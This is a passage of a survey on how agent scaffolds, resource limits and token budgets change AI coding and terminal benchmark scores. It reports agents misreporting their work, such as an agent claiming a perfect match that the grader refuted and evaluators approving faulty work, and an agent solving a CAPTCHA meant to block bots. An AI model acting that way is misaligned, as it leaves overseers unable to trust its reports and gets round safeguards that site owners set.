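Removing one weaker model cuts the model's share from 80% to 33%, even though the scaffolds stay the same. The remaining differences are so small that much of the 50% for interaction is probably luck. The scaffold's share is 88% in the grid from Zhang and colleagues, who picked closely matched models and very different scaffolds. These shares depend on which models and scaffolds an experiment includes, so they can't be used to determine whether models or scaffolds matter more in general.

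Score ranges also depend on which scaffolds and models are tested. *Doc2Harness* (2026) cites a benchmark, Claw-SWE-Bench, on which scores varied by 27.4 points across scaffolds and 29.4 points across models. A single poor scaffold or weak model is enough to widen either range.

### Why some gaps are so large

Zhang and colleagues collected examples in which a new scaffold raised a model's score. Grok 4 solved 58.6% of SWE-bench Verified in SWE-agent and between 72% and 75% in the scaffold of its developer, xAI. On SWE-Bench Pro, Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% in a standard scaffold and 55.4% in Claude Code. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, changing the prompt, supporting software and checks raised one model's score from 52.8% to 66.5%. These gaps are much bigger than those for GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 on the repaired SWE-Bench Pro.

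Selective reporting accounts for some of the contrast. Few people publish a new scaffold that makes no difference, so a list of striking examples is poor evidence about the typical case. Donahue (2026), in *The Harness Moves the Score*, tried to be more systematic by comparing 64 pairs of leaderboard entries with the same model and different scaffolds. The median gap was 16 points, but for part of the data Donahue paired each model's lowest entry with its highest, which biases the result toward large gaps. The article also reports that Claude Code beat CORE-Agent on every Claude generation tested on CORE-Bench, but it lists only three models and omits Opus 4.1, which scored 9 points lower with Claude Code than with CORE-Agent. Selection can't be the whole explanation, though, because *Harness-Bench* and *Finding the Right Fit* report every combination in their main grids and still contain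 some very large gaps.

Tuning a scaffold to a benchmark also raises scores. In Donahue's count, a scaffold built for the benchmark beat a general one in 34 of 36 pairs. That fits METR's result, since nobody built Claude Code or Codex for its tasks. Tuning doesn't explain why Opus 5 does badly in Pi and GPT-6 Astra does well, because both ran in the same general-purpose software.

Weaker models seem to depend more on their scaffold, at least at the bottom of the range. In *Harness-Bench*, models with higher average scores varied less between scaffolds, with a rank correlation of −0.76 (−0.67 without Qwen3.8-27B). *Mingbird* (Wang and Huang, 2026) reports an extreme case, using a scaffold built for models small enough to run on a laptop. A two-billion-parameter model scored 0.821 in it and 0.271 in the best of three alternatives. The developers tested their own product, so the gap may be overstated,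 but early stopping is a plausible cause. The logs show that in 53 of the small model's 54 runs in the other scaffolds, the agent stopped within two minutes, although it had at least ninety. Mingbird checks that the requested files exist before it lets the model finish.

This pattern doesn't hold among stronger models. Starace predicted that more capable models would be less sensitive to the scaffold, but the data contradicted this. Opus 4.7 had the largest gap of the five models on the harder questions when failed web requests were excluded. In *PolyWorkBench*, the model with the highest score also had the largest gap.

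Unequal budgets explain little of the difference in scores in these experiments. Using four times as many tokens did not improve Opus 4.5's results in Claude Code. On GAIA's second level, ReAct averaged 22 tool calls per attempt, compared with 9 and 6 for the planning scaffolds, yet Opus 4.7 scored lowest with ReAct. GPT-6 Astra cost $4.66 per Terminal-Bench task in Pi and $19.94 in a scaffold from DeepSeek, where it scored 8 points lower. Budgets could matter more across a public leaderboard, where one team may spend far more than another.

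The best-supported explanation is a mismatch between what a model tends to do and what the scaffold can handle. Li, Zhou and colleagues traced several such mismatches in the logs. Pi's command line has no default time limit, so a command that hangs can block the agent for the rest of the run, as happened in 34 runs. GPT-6 Astra set its own time limits on most commands and largely avoided the problem. OpenHands ends a run when the model repeats the same failing action. It stopped 55 runs this way, and in 48 of them Kimi K3 was repeating an edit request without the text to insert. One of these runs ended after the agent had finished a design but before it had written any code. The same design passed in Pi.

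Qwen3.8-27B's collapse in Goose looks similar. The sampled logs contain 69 requests for tools that didn't exist, 68 of them for a tool to read files. Goose has no tool for reading text files, and other models used the command line instead. OpenCode has one, and Qwen made no such mistakes there. A builder could probably fix problems like these with a small change, but until they are fixed, they can lower a model's performance far more than any difference in planning or prompts.

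How much such a mismatch lowers a model's score depends on the task. Kimi K3's scores varied by 1.7 points between scaffolds on the repaired SWE-Bench Pro and by 17.5 points on Terminal-Bench 4. GLM-5.3's varied by 0.9 and 11.1 points. The comparison is not exact, because the two experiments used different sets of scaffolds. But a model that already solves 97% of the tasks in an ordinary scaffold has little left to gain from a better one, and Terminal-Bench 4 allows up to eight hours per task, which leaves more time for something to go wrong.

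### Disclosing or fixing the scaffold

Zhang and colleagues argue that scores on a long task cannot be used to compare models unless the tester discloses the scaffold. They propose publishing a "Harness Card" with every score. It would list where the agent runs and under what limits, which tools it has, how the scaffold manages context, how it retries and escalates, what it logs, how it checks results, and what needs permission. This would take little work, and a reader comparing two scores could see whether the scaffolds differed in ways that might matter. The card wouldn't show how much those differences affected the scores. To measure that, a tester has to hold the scaffold fixed or vary it on purpose.

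Zhang and colleagues argue more broadly that, among models of similar ability, the scaffold often matters as much as the model or more. This is hard to test fairly because, as they acknowledge, the rankings used to pick similar models also depend on scaffolds. Guo and colleagues found that newer and larger models generally ranked near the top of the Terminal-Bench 2.0 leaderboard, which suggests that the model matters too.

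Testing every model with the same scaffold can favour some models over others. If Terminal-Bench 4 had adopted OpenHands as its standard, Opus 5 would lead GPT-6 Astra by 8 points, but with Pi it would trail by 30 on the same tasks. Zhang and colleagues accept a fixed scaffold as long as the tester names it, but they object that it shuts out real improvements in scaffolds and that companies have reasons not to adopt a common one.

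In *Harness-Bench*, Yao and colleagues used some of the tasks to choose the best scaffold for each model, then compared that choice with a single shared scaffold on the remaining tasks. Choosing a scaffold for each model changed the average score by no more than 0.14 points in either direction and raised the share of tasks completed in full by about 2.6 points. So when the alternatives are all reasonable, a well-chosen shared scaffold may have little effect on an average, even though it can badly misrepresent a particular model.

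Starace suggests running at least one alternative scaffold to see whether the headline number stays about the same, which requires fewer runs than testing every model with every scaffold. METR did this for two models and expects to repeat it from time to time as new models come out.

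## Anthropic's scaffold for building whole applications

Most of the scaffolds compared so far are general-purpose. In *Harness design for long-running application development*, Rajasekaran (2026) describes one he designed at Anthropic specifically to turn a sentence or so of instructions into a working application over several hours, with no person involved.

### Why a single agent fell short

Earlier agents tended to lose track of long tasks as the context window filled up. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also started wrapping up early as it approached what it treated as its limit, a habit Anthropic calls "context anxiety". Compaction didn't fix this, because the same agent carried on with a shortened history. An earlier scaffold therefore used context resets, which started a new agent with an empty context and a file describing the work so far and the next steps.

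Agents also tended to praise their own work, even when a person could see that it was mediocre. A second agent assigned to judge the work was just as lenient at first, since it was a language model too. But Rajasekaran found it much easier to make a separate evaluator sceptical than to make an agent critical of its own output.

### Turning taste into criteria

He started with the visual design of web pages, where no automatic test can decide whether the work is good. Asking a model whether a page is beautiful gives inconsistent answers, so he wrote four criteria:

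- whether the design holds together as a whole
- whether it shows deliberate choices instead of templates and defaults
- whether the spacing, colours and typography are competent
- whether users can find their way around

The first two criteria carried more weight because Claude already did well on the others. The criteria also penalised signs of generic AI design, such as purple gradients over white cards. Rajasekaran gave the evaluator examples he had scored in detail, to match its scores to his own taste.

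One agent built a page. The evaluator opened it in a browser, clicked around, scored it and wrote a critique. The first agent then revised the page or started again. This went on for 5 to 15 rounds and took up to four hours. Scores generally rose and then levelled off, though Rajasekaran regularly preferred a middle version to the last one. Even the first drafts were better than pages made without the criteria, so some of the benefit came from the wording of the prompt rather than the feedback.

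### Planner, generator and evaluator

Anthropic's scaffold for building whole applications used three agents. A planner expanded the user's request into a product specification. Its instructions were to leave out detailed technical design, because a mistake there would spread to everything built on it. A generator then wrote the code one feature at a time, in stages called sprints.

Before each sprint, the generator proposed what it would build and how to test it, and the evaluator reviewed the proposal until the two agreed. They communicated by reading and writing files. After the sprint, the evaluator used the running application as a customer would and also checked its database. It graded product depth, functionality, visual design and code quality. If any grade fell below a fixed threshold, the sprint failed and the generator received a list of faults.

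In early runs, the evaluator found real faults, decided they were unimportant, and approved the work. To tune it, Rajasekaran read its logs for judgments he disagreed with and rewrote its prompt several times.

### A $9 build and a $200 build

The first test was to build a program for making retro video games, with editors for levels and characters and a mode for playing the games. Claude Opus 4.5 built it once alone and once in the full scaffold.

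| | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 20 minutes | $9 |
| Full scaffold | 6 hours | $200 |

The single agent's program looked plausible, but its games didn't work because the characters didn't respond to the controls. In the full scaffold, the planner planned 16 features across ten sprints, and the resulting game was playable, though it still had flaws, including a wall too high to jump over. The evaluator's reports were specific enough to act on. In one, the evaluator noted that a tool for filling a rectangle with tiles placed them only at the points where the user started and stopped dragging.

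The engineer who designed the scaffold wrote this account and judged the results himself, and the program was built only once in each condition. The account is good evidence that the scaffold can produce a working application where a single agent failed, but it can't show how often that would happen. The full scaffold cost 22 times as much as the single agent. A fairer comparison would give the single agent the same $200, either to keep testing and fixing its program or to make 22 attempts.

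### What a stronger model made unnecessary

Rajasekaran argues that every part of a scaffold rests on an assumption about what the model cannot do alone. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* adds that these assumptions become outdated as models improve. The assumed need for context resets was an early example. Opus 4.5 had largely stopped ending its work too early, so Rajasekaran could drop the resets and rely on compaction.

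He first tried to simplify the rest by removing several parts at once, but the results got worse and he couldn't tell which parts had mattered. He then removed one part at a time. Opus 4.6 came out during this work and could build coherently for over two hours, so he dropped the sprints and moved the evaluator to the end of the build. He kept the planner because without it the generator built applications with fewer features.

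He tested the new version by asking for a music production program that runs in a browser.

| Phase | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | 4.7 minutes | $0.46 |
| First build | 2 hours 7 minutes | $71.08 |
| First check | 8.8 minutes | $3.24 |
| Second build | 1 hour 2 minutes | $36.89 |
| Second check | 6.8 minutes | $3.09 |
| Third build | 10.9 minutes | $5.88 |
| Third check | 9.6 minutes | $4.06 |

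The three checks cost $10.39 of the $124.70 total, and the two rebuilds that followed cost another $42.77. The first check found that users couldn't move clips along the timeline. The second found that the record button switched on and off without recording anything. Rajasekaran concludes that an evaluator is worth its cost on work at the limit of what the model can do, but not on easier work. He doesn't report a single-agent build of the music program, so it is unclear how much of it Opus 4.6 could have built alone.

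### How a scaffold can help

Saved state, such as specifications, notes and earlier versions of the code, lets an agent resume work after the scaffold clears or shortens its context. Saved state may matter only on very long jobs. In *Finding the Right Fit*, Li and colleagues found that openJiuwen, one of their four shared scaffolds, had to compress Kimi K3's context in only one of 63 Terminal-Bench 4 tasks.

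Splitting the work lets a scaffold catch faults before later work builds on them. Suppose an application has ten features and the agent gets each one right 90% of the time. If the features are independent, all ten will work in 35% of builds ($0.9^{10}$). If a check after each feature catches half of the faults and the agent fixes those, the figure rises to 60% ($0.95^{10}$).

Outside feedback shows the agent what to fix. Li and colleagues compared runs of the same model on the same task in OpenHands and Pi, and coded 192 error signals and the agent's response to each. In 180 cases the model started its response without a prompt from the scaffold. When it diagnosed the fault or made a targeted repair, it resolved the error in 116 of 133 cases. So models usually repair errors well, provided the scaffold reports them in a usable form.

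In one pair of runs, Kimi K3 had to move some text in an image. It made the same mistake in both scaffolds, which left the image editor waiting for input. Pi never interrupted the command, so the run sat idle until the 40-minute deadline. OpenJiuwen stopped the command after five minutes and reported a timeout, and the model then worked out what had gone wrong and finished the task. Luck also helped, because the stuck command had already saved the image.

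A separate checker matters because agents' final checks of their own work often miss errors. Li and colleagues read all 45 of Kimi K3's failed Terminal-Bench 4 runs in openJiuwen. In 35, the agent ended by reporting that it had verified every requirement. Since they read only failures, this doesn't show how often such reports are wrong. One task was to design a games console whose video output matched a reference exactly. The agent compared frame 40 of its output with frame 60 of its own simulation, found no difference, and declared the match perfect, but the grader found 123 wrong pixels.

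OpenJiuwen prompts the model to recheck every requirement before it stops, but this didn't decide the outcome in any of the pairs that Li and colleagues read. On the console task, the model repeated its faulty comparison. A second check probably helps only when it relies on different evidence, such as what Anthropic's evaluator gathered by using the application.

A scaffold's prompts can also raise a score in undesirable ways. When GPT-6 Astra reached a CAPTCHA, a test meant to block automated programs, it stopped and asked the user to complete it. OpenJiuwen automatically sent a message telling it to continue, and the model then solved the CAPTCHA itself and passed the task. In Pi and DeepSeek's scaffold, the run scored zero because it ended when the model asked for help.

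### The same API service with and without extra checks

*Are Harnesses Worth the Cost?* (Jain, 2026), published on Martin Fowler's software-engineering site, reports a more controlled comparison. Agents built the same product-search service ten times with a harness and ten times without one. A run counted as a success only if the service passed all 178 tests in an independent set. The runs "without a harness" still used an ordinary coding agent. In the harness runs, the agents also received formal specifications, worked examples and tools for testing the service as they built it.

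GPT-6 Sol succeeded in all ten runs both with and without the additions, which raised its average cost from $0.41 to $2.68 and its average time from about 7 minutes to 20. The cheaper GPT-6 Luna succeeded in 3 of 10 runs without the additions and 10 of 10 with them, at $0.27 per run, a third less than Sol cost without them.

Luna's improvement is too large to put down to luck, but ten successes don't establish near-perfect reliability. A system that succeeds 75% of the time would pass ten runs in a row about once in 18 tries. The experiment also covers only one service, and it added specifications and tests together, so the specifications may have helped Luna more than the tests did. Still, Sol had no failures to prevent, which fits Rajasekaran's view that checks are unnecessary for work the model already does reliably.

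### Have models absorbed their scaffolds?

If a stronger model can do without sprints, training may eventually replace much of what scaffolds supply. An early attempt to put scaffolds and training on the same scale came from Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. They reviewed improvements that developers make after a model's main training, including tools, prompting methods, scaffolds and further training on small datasets. For each one, they estimated a compute-equivalent gain:

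$$\text{CEG} = \frac{C'}{C}$$

Here $C$ is the computing power used to train the model, and $C'$ is the computing power needed to train a plain model that performs as well as the improved one. Most of the methods had gains above 5, and some had gains above 20.

The evidence on scaffolds was thin. Only one of the three scaffolding methods listed, an agent called LATS that searches over possible solutions, had enough data for an estimate. Its gain was above 10 on a programming benchmark, but it used about 80 times as much computing power to answer each question. The estimated gain also depended on outside estimates of the computing power that went into GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

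Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own and had little confidence in any single estimate. Some estimates rested on long extrapolations. On one test, for example, GPT-4 scored 15 points more than GPT-3.5, which used roughly a tenth of the training compute, while LATS scored 39 points more than a simpler agent. If each tenfold increase in training compute adds 15 points, the gain from LATS is equivalent to multiplying training compute by $10^{39/15}$, or about 400.

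Later work extended the method more than it tested these numbers. In a write-up on the AI Alignment Forum, Eli and Joel tried to forecast future gains, but described their work as unfinished and partly guesswork. Epoch AI applied the measure to reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering, and warned that the data were scarce and possibly contaminated. In 2023, asking a model to think step by step was an add-on with an estimated gain above 9. Reasoning models changed the baseline because they have much of that gain built in, so that part can't be added again.

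The same may be happening to scaffolds. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) proposes that training on coding-agent work teaches models what to try next, how to recover from a failed step and when to stop. In its experiments on machine-learning engineering, adding search trees, separate planners or several coordinated workers to a plain coding agent helped little and often did harm. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) raises a similar hypothesis, but the earlier studies it draws on kept task-specific scaffolding in every variant, so they could not measure its contribution.

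micjm's *Smart models probably don't need their own harness* (2026) reanalyzed coding results from the company Ramp and found that the strongest models lost little in a generic scaffold. The pattern has exceptions. Muse Wonder lost 0.8 points and GPT-6.1 Terra lost 9.8, although they had almost the same score on a general index of ability.

### When training cannot replace the scaffold

Gai, Block and Risteski (2026), in *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations*, directly tested whether a model can absorb what a scaffold does. They ran a small model in a scaffold, recorded its runs, and trained a "student" model on the records. They then checked whether the student could match the scaffolded model without using a scaffold.

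One task was to write valid strings of 64 nested brackets of four kinds. The other was Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes a box onto a target, here on a five-by-five grid. For both tasks, one scaffold let the model take a step and then decided whether to undo it, with probability

$$p = \max\left(\varepsilon,\; 1 - \frac{V_{\text{after}}}{V_{\text{before}}}\right)$$

where $V$ is the chance that the model would reach a valid solution from that point. A step that cuts the chance from 0.8 to 0.4 has a 50% probability of being undone. The small constant $\varepsilon$ means that even a good step is occasionally undone. A second scaffold, used only for Sokoban, kept a queue of positions and explored the most promising one first, considering only the two moves that the model rated most likely.

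Students of the same size as the original model never matched these scaffolds. Those trained only on the records did worse than the original model without a scaffold, and those that started from the original model did about as well as it did without one. Training on twenty times as many records made almost no difference, so a lack of data probably doesn't explain the gap.

Larger students did better. On Sokoban, the largest ones overtook the model with the undoing scaffold. With the queue-based scaffold, the gap shrank from 65 points to 13.

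Gai and colleagues also report that a same-size student can learn a simpler scaffold, which deletes the last four brackets whenever a checker flags a mistake, but the evidence for this is weaker. On familiar strings, the original model already scored 95% alone, while the best student scored 97% and the model with a perfect checker scored 99.6%. When the mix of brackets changed, the student scored 68% and the model with the checker scored 87%.

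Writing out more reasoning also helped. On arithmetic problems with 20 steps, a model matched the scaffold only when it was trained to write out at least 19 of the steps.

Gai and colleagues then prove that a class of students cannot match some scaffolds. Their example is deciding whether a route exists between two points in a network of $N$ points with one-way links. In a scaffold, the model only has to determine whether one point links directly to another. Ordinary software tracks the points already reached and needs at most $N^2$ of these answers to find out whether a route exists.

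The student has to answer from the whole network at once. Under standard assumptions, a transformer (the usual design for language models) with a fixed number of layers can compute only what a circuit of fixed depth can, a class known as $\mathsf{TC}^0$. Letting it write a short chain of reasoning first doesn't help. If the chain has about $c\log_2 n$ symbols for an input of length $n$, with $k$ possible symbols at each place, the number of possible chains is

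$$k^{c\log_2 n} = n^{c\log_2 k}$$

which is few enough for a wide circuit to check them all in parallel. Most complexity theorists believe that no $\mathsf{TC}^0$ circuit can solve this route-finding problem in general. If they are right, no such student can match the scaffold on every network.

The proof doesn't cover models that write long chains of reasoning, as current ones do. It also concerns networks of unlimited size, so it doesn't conflict with larger students catching up on small puzzles.

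The last experiments used competition mathematics. Qwen3-1.7B solved about 31% of the problems alone and 43.6% in a scaffold that made 85 calls and combined separate attempts into new solutions. A student model of the same size levelled off near 36%, keeping less than half of the gain. A four-billion-parameter student beat the scaffold, although a larger model would probably solve more of these problems anyway. Gai and colleagues also tried the scaffold on QED-Nano, a small model that its developers had trained intensively to write proofs. Versions with up to seven calls brought no clear benefit, but one with 40 calls did.

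## Terminal-Bench and the effects of tools, machine limits and token budgets

The computer an agent works on, the commands it can use and its token limit all affect its score, even when the model and the scaffold's main loop stay the same. Several experiments on these factors use Terminal-Bench, the benchmark of command-line tasks.

### How a task works

Each task comes with an instruction, a software environment, tests and a reference solution that demonstrates a valid approach (*On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities*, 2026). The environment is a container, which is sealed off and behaves like a separate computer with its own files and programs. The instruction states a goal, and the agent chooses the method. For example, one task requires fitting a Bayesian network, a statistical model of how several variables depend on one another.

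*Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026) explains that Terminus 2, the scaffold that comes with Terminal-Bench, turns the model's output into keystrokes in a terminal session that stays open. When the agent stops, tests check the end result. There is no partial credit, so an agent that passes nine tests out of ten scores zero.

For Terminal-Bench 3.0, the maintainers moved the tests to a second container, which receives a copy of the agent's finished files. This prevents many ways of cheating and lets them regrade old runs when they repair a test. They also began telling the agent its time limit.

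### Memory and processor limits

Terminal-Bench 2.0 recommends an amount of memory and processing power for each task, but testers can enforce the recommendation in different ways. They set both the amount a container is guaranteed and the amount at which the system kills it. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) reports that when the company set both to the recommended figure, a momentary jump in memory use could kill a container, and as many as 6% of tasks failed because of errors mostly unrelated to the model's ability. Anthropic's scores also didn't match the official leaderboard, whose maintainers used a service that let containers temporarily exceed their allocation.

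Anthropic then ran the benchmark under six sets of limits with the same Claude model, scaffold and tasks.

| | Recommended amount, strictly enforced | Three times that amount | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure errors | 5.8% | 2.1% | 0.5% |
| Change in success rate | – | about +2 points | +6 points |

Increasing resources to as much as three times the recommended amount mainly prevented crashes. The error rate fell by 3.7 points, but the change in the success rate was within the range of chance. Most of the attempts that had crashed would have failed anyway.

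Beyond that level, errors fell by only another 1.6 points while successes rose by almost 4, so more than 2 points of the gain can't have come from avoided crashes. Anthropic's explanation is that the agent could now use approaches that need a lot of memory, such as installing large libraries or running heavy test suites. On the Bayesian network task, some models start by installing the standard Python packages for data science. With tight limits, the container runs out of memory during the installation, before the agent has written any code. Other models write the mathematics from scratch and never hit the limit. Changing the limits could therefore favor one model over another, although Anthropic doesn't report a case where the ranking reversed.

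The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where five times the memory added 1.54 points across 227 problems with ten attempts each. Anthropic saw an effect in the same direction in its other models but did not rigorously test other companies' models.

Anthropic advises readers to doubt leads of less than 3 points unless the testers have documented and matched their setups. In runs by the testing company Artificial Analysis, the top three models on Terminal-Bench 4.0 had scored 67.2%, 65.2% and 64.1% by December 2026. A single tester can remove one source of doubt by giving every model the same machine, but scores still vary by chance. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, by Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, reports that in 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified, a score based on one attempt per task could vary by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which attempt was picked.

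Terminal-Bench's maintainers have since revised 28 of the 89 tasks for version 2.1, fixing faults that included tight resource limits, according to Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1*. For Terminal-Bench 4.0, they used Anthropic's method to choose limits generous enough not to affect the scores. Some settings still matter. For example, Claude Sonnet 5 sometimes reached its cap on output length, and the maintainers had not switched on an option that allows longer outputs.

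### From special commands to a plain terminal

In 2024, many researchers thought that models needed tools designed for them. Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024), in *SWE-agent*, compared a model to a human programmer, who works faster in a good code editor. They built an "agent-computer interface" with special commands for searching a project, viewing files, editing code and running tests. The agent solved 12.5% of SWE-bench, far more than earlier systems. But those systems had to produce a patch without trying it and seeing the result, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the special commands.

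*SWE-MILE* (2026) explains that a later scaffold from the same project, mini-SWE-agent, drops the special commands and leaves the model to search, edit and test with ordinary ones. The leading models reached 96% to 97% on SWE-bench Verified with this small scaffold.

Terminus 2 is similarly plain, and results on Terminal-Bench 2.1 suggest that it has caught up with the model makers' own products.

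| Model | Maker's scaffold | Terminus 2 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 83.4% | 78.2% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 83.1% | 80.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 87.4% | 87.3% |

The first two rows come from the Terminal-Bench leaderboard. GPT-6 Astra's Codex score is from Snorkel AI and its Terminus 2 score is from Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* (2026), so the two runs may have used different machines. Differences between testers can be large. R&D World's *Agentic coding benchmark* (2026) notes that OpenAI reported 88.0% for GPT-5.5, while Anthropic measured about 81% in mini-SWE-agent.

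The catching up may also be partly a ceiling effect, because several models already score around 87%. On the harder Terminal-Bench 4, scaffold choice still mattered a great deal for Claude Opus 5. A plain interface can use more tokens, as it did for Kimi K3 on the repaired SWE-Bench Pro.

### 512 tools and a written plan

An office agent may need far more tools than a coding agent. *EnterpriseOps-Gym* (Malay, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) simulates a company's systems, including customer service, personnel, IT support and email, with 164 database tables and 512 tools. A typical task takes an expert about nine steps. Database queries check the agent's result, and the agent has to pass all of them.

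In most runs, Malay and colleagues gave the agent only the tools that the task required. They also tested adding 5, 10 or 15 tools that looked relevant but weren't needed. Claude Sonnet 4.5's success rate rose by 0.1, 2.4 and 0.6 points respectively, and it wrote 4% to 9% more tokens. The extra tools did no visible harm, and there is little sign that they helped. They didn't test offering all 512 tools at once, which might be harder to handle. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) goes further and argues that a terminal is enough, even on business platforms with as many as 83 ready-made tools.

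A good plan made much more difference. Experts had written step-by-step plans for the tasks, and these raised the scores of three weaker models by 14 to 35 points in the three hardest areas of work. Malay and colleagues also tried several ways of planning with Sonnet 4.5:

| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Customer service | IT support | Personnel |
|---|---|---|---|
| No separate plan | 16.7% | 17.6% | 21.6% |
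| Plan written by the model | 27.4% | 22.2% | 30.4% |
| Model's plan, with a helper agent for each part | 16.2% | 20.0% | 18.5% |
| Plan written by an expert | 55.7% | 33.3% | 56.5% |

They conclude that planning, rather than tool use, is the main bottleneck. In one failed run, for example, the agent had to attach a help article to a customer's case and email the customer. It had the tools for both steps, but it labelled the article in a way that broke company policy, and it never sent the email because it lacked an address. It could have found the address by looking up the contact on the case and then that person's user record.

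Better planning alone would probably help less than the expert plans did, because an expert plan also includes part of the solution, such as which policies apply and where to look things up. Even with an expert plan, Sonnet 4.5 failed two thirds of the IT tasks, so following a plan was still difficult.

Newer models have made progress, but the benchmark remains hard. In July 2026, Artificial Analysis' *EnterpriseOps-Gym-AA* (2026) ranked Claude Fable 5 first, with 51% of tasks completed and 79% of individual checks passed. With about five checks per task, an agent that passed 79% of checks would complete only about 29% of tasks ($0.79^{5.3}$) if failures were spread at random, so the failures must be concentrated in certain tasks. Fable 5 still led in December with 51.1%, according to Artificial Analysis' *EnterpriseOps-Gym-AA Benchmark*, although the company had tested much newer models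 by then, including GPT-6.2 Astra.

### A score is one point on a curve

Suppose an agent makes four runs. It succeeds in three of them, after 1 million, 3 million and 20 million tokens, and never succeeds in the fourth. A tester with a cap of 2 million tokens would report 25%, one with a cap of 10 million would report 50%, and one with a cap of 30 million would report 75%. In general, the score at budget $t$ is

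$$S(t) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} s_i\,\mathbf{1}(\kappa_i \le t)$$

Here $N$ is the number of runs, $s_i$ is 1 if run $i$ ever reaches a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and $\kappa_i$ is the number of tokens the run had used when it first reached one. The term $\mathbf{1}(\kappa_i \le t)$ is 1 if $\kappa_i$ is within the token budget $t$ and 0 otherwise.

*FC-SWE* (2026) gives a measured curve for an agent allowed up to 11 attempts at each of 500 software tasks. The benchmark's tests run after every attempt, and the agent tries again only if they fail.

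| Attempts allowed | Average tokens per task (estimated) | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.36 million | 27.9% |
| 2 | 4.06 million | 36.3% |
| 4 | 6.98 million | 48.1% |
| 6 | 9.40 million | 53.0% |
| 8 | 11.60 million | 58.0% |
| 11 | 14.51 million | 61.1% |

Each extra million tokens adds about 5 points at first and about 1 by the end. If the agent had a 27.9% chance of solving each task on every attempt, two attempts would solve 48% of the tasks and 11 would solve 97%. The real curve is much flatter because the agent solves the easy tasks early, leaving the ones it rarely or never solves.

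A second version of the model, with further training, solved 38.9% on its first attempt using 1.96 million tokens. That is 11 points better than the original model's first attempt but 4 points worse than the original's score after three attempts. Someone comparing two published scores without knowing the budgets could easily pick the wrong model. The curve also depends on having tests that check whether a solution is correct, which people using an agent at work often don't have.

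### How much a larger budget helps

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, raised the budget on several benchmarks well beyond what testers normally allow. Their paper, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, reports the gains averaged over six models.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (upper end) | Raised to | Gain in points |
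|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The FrontierMath figure is uncertain because it comes from only 12 problems. The small gains on the two software benchmarks depend on the token budget the comparison starts from. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the budget from 1 million tokens instead, to 10 million, improved performance on them by about 25%. This is consistent with METR's finding that Opus 4.5 did no better with 32 million tokens than with 8 million, since that comparison also started from a large budget.

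These curves can't go down, because McFadyen and colleagues let the model submit up to 999 answers per run and counted the run as a success if any was right, even when the model had no way of knowing which one. Counting only the first or the last answer lowered the scores on most of the benchmarks. An agent that keeps working can replace a correct answer with a wrong one, and the curves don't show this.

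How an agent spends its tokens also affects its score. With 10 million tokens per Terminal-Bench task, one long run solved 65.7% of the tasks. When the same budget was split evenly among ten shorter runs, at least one run succeeded on 72.0%. On Humanity's Last Exam, the same split raised the figure from 41.7% to 60.6%. At smaller budgets, the long run did better on Terminal-Bench, probably because a tenth of the budget was too little to finish a task.

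Token budgets matter most on long tasks. AISI found that when a task took skilled people twice as long, agents needed roughly 1.6 to 2 times as many tokens, so a fixed cap cuts off the longest tasks first. One of AISI's tests is a simulated attack on a company's network that would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens. With a cap of 2.5 million tokens, the best models in AISI's cyber tests had an 80% chance of completing tasks about 2 hours long. Raising the cap to 50 million tokens increased that length to about 14 hours.

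AISI used the lower cap because, without it, the models solved so many of the tasks that AISI couldn't calculate a time horizon. The capped results understated what the models could do, but AISI could use them to compare the models.

### Very long tasks

The effect of allowing an agent more tokens can't be judged from how many it happens to use. In *SWE-Marathon*, Desai, Hu and colleagues (2026) set 20 projects, such as writing a C compiler or a working copy of the chat program Slack, and estimated that each would take an expert 40 to 400 hours. They tested 13 pairings of model and scaffold, with five attempts per project, and none solved 30% or more. The average attempt used 27.2 million tokens and the largest used 877 million.

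Within each project, the attempts that used the fewest tokens succeeded 11.3% of the time and those that used the most succeeded 8.3% of the time. On one project, successful attempts used about a quarter as many tokens as failed ones. This doesn't mean a smaller budget would have helped, because stuck agents keep using tokens. In one attempt, the agent made the same tool call 877 times in a row.

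The models wrote only about 0.5% of all these tokens. The rest were mostly instructions and earlier results that the scaffold sent back to the model at every step. As a result, the same token budget allows much more work in some scaffolds than in others. The median attempt by GPT-5.5 used 0.4 million tokens in Terminus 2 and 4.8 million in Codex. A cap of 4 million would have stopped more than half of its attempts in Codex, but not a typical attempt in Terminus 2.

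Terminus 2 summarized the history (compaction) in 71 graded attempts, and none of them succeeded, compared with 8.9% of the other graded attempts. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The summaries may have left out something the agent needed, or the attempts that lasted long enough to need a summary may already have been going badly.

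## What an agent sees and what an experienced colleague already knows

A scaffold builds a new prompt before each step an agent takes, so it controls how much the agent can see of its own earlier work. *Same Model, Different Harness* (Lewis, 2026) tested how much this matters for coding agents.

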